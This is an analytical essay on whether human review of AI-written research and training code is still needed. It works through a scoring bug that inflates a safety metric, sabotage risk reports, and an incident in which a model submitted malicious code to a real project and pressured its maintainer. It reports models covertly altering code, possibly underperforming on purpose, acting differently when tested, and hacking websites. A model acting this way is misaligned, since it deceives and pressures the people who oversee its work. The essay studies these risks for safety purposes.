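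### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tests and AI reviewers could replace human reviewers if checking code were a mechanical job. In *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks, whose answers are easy to verify, from fuzzy tasks, which take judgement to assess. A programming contest problem is crisp because an automatic checker already has the right outputs. Leike argues that fuzzy tasks are harder to automate and are the reason safety research is difficult to hand over to AI.

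In *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues count writing the code for an experiment as crisp, though they accept that it involves many judgement calls about details. Those judgement calls are a good reason to treat it as fuzzy. Nobody knows the result of an experiment in advance, so there is no right answer to check the code's output against. Instead there is a specification, a written description of what the code should do. An agent might be asked to measure the share of questions that each model answers correctly, with no instructions for when a model leaves a question blank, gives two answers, or stops halfway because the computer ran out of memory. The agent has to decide what to do in these cases, and somebody then has to judge whether its decisions suit the purpose of the experiment.

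A longer specification would settle some of these questions, but programmers often discover them only while writing the code. Augment's Pair Reviewer helps people compare code with a specification, and Kiro can generate tests from one, but a person still has to decide whether the specification covered everything that mattered.

Some research avoids this difficulty. When researchers can state a requirement in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust its author. Most safety research is experimental, though, and its requirements are hard to state formally.

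### A bug that flatters a safety technique

Repeated testing removes only the errors that the tests and scores reveal. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation provides a simple example. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how far the strong model rises above its teacher. A common measure is the performance gap recovered:

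performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score)

The strong model's best score is the one it gets after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right and the strong model's best score is 800. A student that gets 680 right has recovered 80 points of the 200-point gap between those scores, or 40%.

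Now suppose an agent wrote the scoring program, and it leaves unanswered questions out of the total instead of marking them wrong. Technique A produces a student that answers every question, while Technique B produces one that leaves a question blank when it is unsure.

| Technique | Right | Blank | Wrong | Real gap recovered | Reported gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 680 | 0 | 320 | 40% | 40% |
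| B | 660 | 120 | 220 | 30% | 75% |
| B after more tuning | 600 | 250 | 150 | 0% | 100% |

B looks almost twice as good as A, though it is worse. The automatic tests all pass because they check only that the program reads the answers and produces a percentage. If an agent tunes B to raise the reported score, the score can reach 100% even when the student does no better than its weak teacher. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs work to raise it. Something similar happened in SpecBench, where further searching raised the agents' visible scores and often widened the worst gaps.

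A person who read the scoring program would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, since the relevant part might be only 20 lines long. They might also find it without reading the code, by running the program on answers they had already marked by hand. But that works only if some of those answers are blank, and a person who thought to include blank answers would already partly suspect the mistake.

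The example makes a strong case for having someone other than the author check the code that does the measuring, but it does not prove that people have to read all the code. The measuring code is usually a small part of the whole, and every later round of correction depends on it.

### Why flattering errors last longer

Bugs that make a technique look better are more likely to go unnoticed, because a researcher whose promising technique scores badly will look for a bug, while one whose technique scores well is more likely to start writing the paper. Suppose 20 experiments each have a scoring bug, and half of the bugs raise the technique's score while half lower it. If researchers find nine of the ten bugs that lower scores but only two of the ten that raise them, nine bugs remain, and eight of those raise scores. Averaging the results of many experiments would not cancel these errors out.

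The bias can also work against good ideas. If colleagues expect an unfashionable idea to fail, they might not investigate when a bug makes it fail, and the field could lose a good technique.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a possible case of uneven scrutiny outside coding. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Three had first said it was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

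The follow-up may have cleared up real misunderstandings. But if Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, it would have missed any misunderstandings behind the reassuring answers.

If one model writes the code for many safety experiments, it may also make the same mistake in several of them, and the results will seem to confirm one another. A company that combines those results to argue that its new model is safe will be more confident than it should be.

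### Do faults show up in use?

Many faults show up without anybody reading the code. If a payroll program pays people the wrong amount, they complain, and an engineer finds and fixes the fault. METR also relied on evidence from use when it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

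Other faults can last a long time because nothing visibly breaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the company's models from helping with bioweapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have alerted a reviewer. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to search them. Nearly a year of ordinary use did not expose the fault, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

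Errors in research findings are even less likely to become obvious on their own, because a false conclusion doesn't cause a crash. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later experiments or practical failures expose undetected mistakes, but they argue that alignment research has no safe way for this to happen. If a company's overall assessment of a model is too optimistic, the company may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and the resulting harm could be catastrophic. This objection applies even when all four requirements for correction hold, since a company can learn from a failure only if it still has time to act.

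### Better reviewers and better tests

One argument for relying on automated checks is that they are improving quickly. AI reviewers sometimes find faults that a person would have little reason to look for. Anthropic reports that its reviewer examined a change to TrueNAS, a storage system, and found an older bug in the adjacent code. The bug silently cleared the store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised data. Held-out tests can also help, and one that scored blank answers correctly would have exposed Technique B.

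But someone has to know what such a test should check. SpecBench could include good held-out tests because people know how a finished database should behave. In a new experiment, people are less sure what a correct result looks like, and an AI reviewer that misreads the specification in the same way as the coding agent will approve the agent's mistake. Automated checks could still be good enough, but the people who want to rely on them need to show that they are.

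A company can test AI reviewers by comparing them with expert programmers on the same research code, because the experts can already judge whether that code matches its purpose. Such comparisons will be much harder for future tasks that no person can do. Until AI reviewers do well in them, careful human review of the most important code is the safer choice. It would slow AI development, which would be a serious disadvantage for a company in a race, though people who think development is moving too fast would welcome it.

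Another objection is that reading code never revealed much about how a model behaves. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so someone could understand every line of the training program and still not know whether the finished model will lie. Researchers find that out by running tests. But the tests are also programs, and their results are of little use if they don't measure what the researchers think they do. Reading the test code can stop researchers from trusting a faulty measurement, although it can't establish that the model is safe.

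### Models that help to build their successors

These problems are most serious at AI companies, where models write code that trains and tests later models. A fault in that code can affect both the next model and the test that should have revealed the damage. Such a fault could come from an ordinary mistake or from sabotage, in which a model deliberately tampers with the company's systems or research.

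In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models acting as autonomous agents covertly changed code. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but that it would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. These findings make it unwise to assume that every harmful change will be accidental, though neither shows that a model has sabotaged its successor.

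In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if its models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing that work, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight.

At that time, a person had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases. This requirement covered the large majority of the nontrivial code that directly served model development or the company's infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes, and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. It could raise concerns but not block a change.

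Human review was therefore least consistent for early research code, where a scoring bug like the one in the example would probably occur. Anthropic had good reason to review infrastructure more strictly, since a security hole there could expose the whole company. But people can still become convinced that a safety technique works because of an experiment whose code is never merged into the shared codebase.

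Anthropic also found that people were not very careful when they approved an agent's commands one at a time. It suggested they had become less cautious because almost none of the commands were malicious. Yu and colleagues suspected the same habituation among GitHub reviewers. Most users at Anthropic had also set Claude Code to accept its code changes automatically, though they still often read or skimmed the results.

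By the summer of 2026, almost everyone at the company was using auto mode, in which people no longer approve each action. Willison reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Cat Wu of Anthropic said the main risks, such as outsiders planting malicious instructions for the agent to read, were far lower in this mode than with an average human reviewer. Wu may well be right, since a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day provides little protection. But this comparison doesn't show whether the finished code measures the right thing.

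### How much human review was supposed to catch

Anthropic's February report covers eight routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, three of which depend heavily on code. METR reviewed a separate sabotage report, nearly identical to this part of the February one, and judged whether each route really added little risk.

| What a model might do | What it would take | How much Anthropic relied on monitoring and review | Did METR agree that the risk was small? |
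|---|---|---|---|
| Do slightly worse work throughout safety research | Many simple actions | Weakly | Mostly |
| Sabotage a few important experiments or systems | A few difficult actions | Moderately | Yes |
| Leave security holes for later models to use | A few difficult actions | Moderately | Yes |

Anthropic argued that it would not have to catch every attempt at targeted sabotage, because one clear discovery would lead it to search for others, and it could undo most of the damage if it acted fairly quickly. If each attempt had a 10% chance of discovery, Anthropic would have an 88% chance of discovering at least one of 20 attempts, but only a 27% chance of discovering at least one of three. These figures hold only if the chances are independent. If all 20 attempts relied on the same blind spot, the company might discover none of them.

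If a model deliberately does slightly worse work, people may see every fault and still not recognise the sabotage, because a deliberate bug can look exactly like an accidental one. Anthropic considered monitoring a weak protection against this and relied mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no inclination to do it. It added that Claude did not usually carry out any critical part of the research without frequent human participation and review. Under those conditions, it thought sabotage of this kind was unlikely to make an experiment or a safeguard take more than four times as long. Anthropic expected the protection from human involvement to weaken as agents took on more of the research.

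METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought parts of the argument were weak. It mainly doubted the tests that had found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened. It also recommended that people try to get bad changes through pull-request review to find out how many it would catch. For other important checks, it advised using several different AI models and having people verify their judgements.

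These recommendations show how little anyone knew about how well the safeguard worked. A rule that a person must review every change ensures that somebody looks, but not that they would recognise sabotage. METR's judgement was not completely independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR says it reworded only one minor point as a result of the company's checks. METR later worked inside Anthropic to test how the company monitors its agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes weaknesses in the monitoring that current models would find very hard to exploit.

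### What changed by August

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report describes a pull-request reviewer that runs on Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's code reviews. He may be right, since the company's main repository was soon taking in more changes than people could plausibly read. But the AI reviewer is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic already had one in February, when human review was also compulsory. In June, WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reported that people were still responsible for approvals, but a person can be responsible for approving a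 change without having read it closely.

By August, Anthropic was explicitly arguing for iterative correction. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the report, argues that a model that took harmful actions would probably do so more than once, that some of those actions would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and that the company would detect at least one and fix the problem. Anthropic limits this claim to damage it could still undo, and excludes models doing slightly worse work throughout safety research, which is hard to detect.

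The argument also relies on the claim that current models are not good at hiding misaligned behaviour. If that is true, Anthropic's finding no severe sabotage is good evidence that there has been none. But Anthropic would also find none if models were better at hiding it than the company believes.

Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice in time. He cites one of Anthropic's evaluations, in which models had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic's records contained evidence of this, but nobody looked at them closely enough until a failure at OpenAI prompted the company to review them. The case was also a success for iterative correction, since Anthropic did eventually find and report the incidents.

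According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also disclosed that its training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning. If that pressure taught the models to hide their intentions, as similar pressure did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, their reasoning would show less evidence of later failures, and reviewers would have to rely more on the code.

### Malicious code in a real project

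In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often models behave this way in normal use.

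The maintainer was an outsider with no part in the test. Their role shows that code review can matter even when the reviewer knows nothing about AI safety, because a person who can refuse a change can keep a misaligned model's code from reaching users. It also shows that a model may try to influence the reviewer as well as change the code. A maintainer has some reason to be wary of strangers, but an engineer who gets dozens of changes a day from the company's own agents has much less reason to be wary of them.

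Correcting the model afterwards was slow. Anthropic had not reviewed the records of the incident when it published its August report, and it did not publish its own assessment, in which it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", until October. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. When asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so teaching it this would not have been enough.

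Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, as they would if correction were working. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. The replay alone can't show how they would treat a maintainer when they believed the situation was real.
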